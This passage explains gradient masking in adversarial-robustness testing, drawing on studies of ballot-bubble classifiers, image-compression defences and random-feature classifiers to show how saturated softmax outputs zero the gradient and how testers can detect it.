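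The ballot-reading networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot* lost their gradients through ordinary training. The paper considers an attacker who works for a ballot printer and prints bubbles that look empty to the voter but that the scanner's classifier reads as marked. The researchers trained six kinds of model to read the bubbles, from a linear classifier with about 2,000 weights to vision transformers with more than 56 million. None of these models is used in a real scanner.

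One training set had 42,679 greyscale images of clearly blank or clearly filled bubbles, each 40 by 50 pixels. Another added about 424,000 artificial marks close to the borderline. The researchers ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles, and checked at each step whether the largest entry of the gradient was exactly 0.

For a ResNet-20 trained on the clear bubbles, the gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 images. For a small convolutional network trained the same way, it was zero for all 500 marked bubbles and none of the blank ones. That network gave the blank bubbles an average probability of about 10^−21 of being marked, so a very small probability can still leave a nonzero gradient. The linear classifier had no zero gradients.

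The task probably explains why this happened without a defence. Blank and filled bubbles are easy to tell apart, and the models reached 100% accuracy on them within a few passes through the data. The standard loss keeps falling as the logits grow, so further training makes an already perfect classifier more confident. When the researchers added borderline marks to the training images, the ResNet-20 had zero gradients for 179 of the 1,000 bubbles instead of all of them.

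To trace the zeros, they worked through the final layer by hand for two artificial marks that look alike. For one of them, the logits for "marked" and "blank" were 49.2 and −48.6. The softmax computes

- e^49.2 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 for "marked"
- e^−48.6 ≈ 8.0 × 10^−22 for "blank"

Adding the two gives 2.4 × 10^21 again, because the smaller number is far below the seventh digit of the larger. The computed probability of "marked" is therefore exactly 1. The probability of "blank" should be about 3.4 × 10^−43, but the program returned 0. The correct answer is "marked", so p − y is (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0), and backpropagation passes zeros to every earlier layer.

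For the other mark, the logits were 18.5 and −18.1. The probability of "blank" was 1.3 × 10^−16 rather than 0, and the gradient was also nonzero.

32-bit numbers can be as small as about 1.4 × 10^−45, with fewer digits of precision, so 3.4 × 10^−43 need not have become 0. Some software replaces such numbers with 0 to save time. Even where it doesn't, multiplying by a few small weights in earlier layers could reduce the gradient to 0. The researchers also note that PyTorch by default performs convolutions on some graphics processors in a format with fewer digits, which could add to the problem. They didn't test 64-bit arithmetic, which can hold probabilities down to about 10^−308 and should preserve the gradient for both marks.

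### Restoring the attack on the ballots

The DLR loss needs a third logit, and a marked-or-blank classifier has only two. The researchers therefore kept just the numerator, the wrong logit minus the right one, which is the Carlini–Wagner loss again. They ran APGD with both losses on 1,000 bubbles that each model had classified correctly. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

| Network and training images | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
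|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | Standard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Logit difference | 0% | 0.5% | 50% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, borderline marks added | Standard | 83.2% | 35.3% | 35.5% | 35.6% |
| | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small convolutional, clear bubbles | Standard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Small convolutional, borderline marks added | Standard | 0% | 50% | 50.2% | 50% |
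| | Logit difference | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

On the small network trained with borderline marks, the attack using the standard loss failed on 498 of the 1,000 bubbles at 64/255. In the earlier PGD test, the same network had zero gradients for 498 of the 500 marked bubbles and none of the blank ones. The attack evidently flipped the blank bubbles but could not flip the marked ones with zero gradients.

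The table also shows that a zero gradient was not evidence of either weakness or strength, so the logit loss was needed to tell which networks were robust. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles had no gradient at all, but it was hard to fool at small budgets, since the logit loss also failed at 4/255 and 8/255. The ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks had a gradient for most images and was easier to fool at every budget below 255/255.

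Printing weakened the attack. The researchers printed the altered images of blank bubbles on an office laser printer, scanned them, and cleaned the scans with a denoising network. Before printing, every model misread all the images at 16/255, a change the researchers judged invisible on paper. After printing, the linear classifier still misread all of them and one vision transformer misread 86.4%, but the ResNet-20 misread only 3.8% and two other convolutional networks misread none.

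The researchers calculate that even an attack with a 10% success rate could overturn a two-point lead if 12% of voters leave the contest blank. They assume that some voters will submit their ballots even after the scanner flags them for having two votes.

### Checking whether the gradient is masked

A tester who has only the standard loss and a reassuring accuracy figure can look for signs that the attack has failed. One sign is a success rate that levels off below 100% as the budget grows, since a working attack must reach 100% once the budget allows any image to replace any other. PGD with the standard loss fooled the ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks on 83.4% of bubbles at 4/255 and at every larger budget up to 255/255. The remaining 16.6% is close to the 17.9% of bubbles that had zero gradients in the researchers' other test. A zero gradient gives the attack no direction to follow,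 so a larger budget doesn't help.

*Keep It Real* applies this check to defences that compress and rebuild an image before passing it to an ImageNet classifier. Under 400 steps of PGD at 16/255, nearly all the defences fell to about 1% accuracy or less. One, Hyperprior, kept 77.8%, compared with 79.2% on clean images.

The researchers then replaced the gradient through Hyperprior with random numbers, and accuracy under attack was about the same, 76.6%, so the true gradient had been no more useful than noise. When they took the gradient from a second network trained to imitate the compressor, accuracy fell to 0.98% at a budget of only 4/255.

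Another sign is that a single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one whose steps are long enough to cross the budget. On the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles, FGSM with the standard loss succeeded on 50% of images at a budget of 64/255 and on all of them at 255/255. PGD, APGD and a third iterative attack succeeded on none at either budget.

That pattern suggests masking, but it conflicts with the study's explanation. If the gradient at the original image is exactly 0, FGSM shouldn't move the image. But its results were nearly the same as those of APGD with the logit loss, so FGSM evidently had a usable gradient. The two tests may have differed in their arithmetic or starting points, but the paper doesn't discuss the conflict.

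The number of steps is worth checking separately, because an attack can look weak only because it stopped early. In *Keep It Real*, one compression defence had an accuracy of 36.1% at 4/255 after 10 steps of PGD, 20.8% after 100, 19.9% after 200 and 19.2% after 400. The small drop between 200 and 400 steps suggests that running PGD for longer would reduce accuracy only slightly, though a different attack might reduce it more.

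Attacks that don't use gradients offer a further comparison. They have less information than a gradient attack on the same model, so they should do worse. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, made this comparison with SPSA, which estimates the slope from the change in the loss between randomly chosen points near the image. They tested random-feature classifiers, which combine many wave-like functions of the input, each with a random frequency. The table shows accuracy under attack for two ways of drawing the frequencies:

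| Classifier and images | Budget | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, clothing | 8/255 | 42.9% | 49.2% |
| Laplacian, Japanese characters | 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| Laplacian, Japanese characters | 55/255 | 59.4% | 8.0% |

The Gaussian classifier passes, because PGD does more damage than SPSA. The Laplacian one clearly fails. Its frequencies come from a heavy-tailed distribution, so some of its waves are extremely short, and Yadav and colleagues blame these for PGD's failure. The gradient at a single point is then nonzero but misleading, because it mostly reflects ripples that the attacker would cross almost at once. SPSA compares points a small distance apart, so it picks up the broader slope.

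SPSA would be less help with a saturated output. If the probability rounds to 1 at every point SPSA tries, the standard loss is always 0, and so is the estimated slope. A gradient-free attack can then fail for the same reason as PGD, and comparing them would wrongly suggest that nothing is masked. The tester can avoid this by giving SPSA the logit difference, or by using an attack that needs only the predicted class, since rounding the probability to 1 doesn't affect where the predicted class changes.
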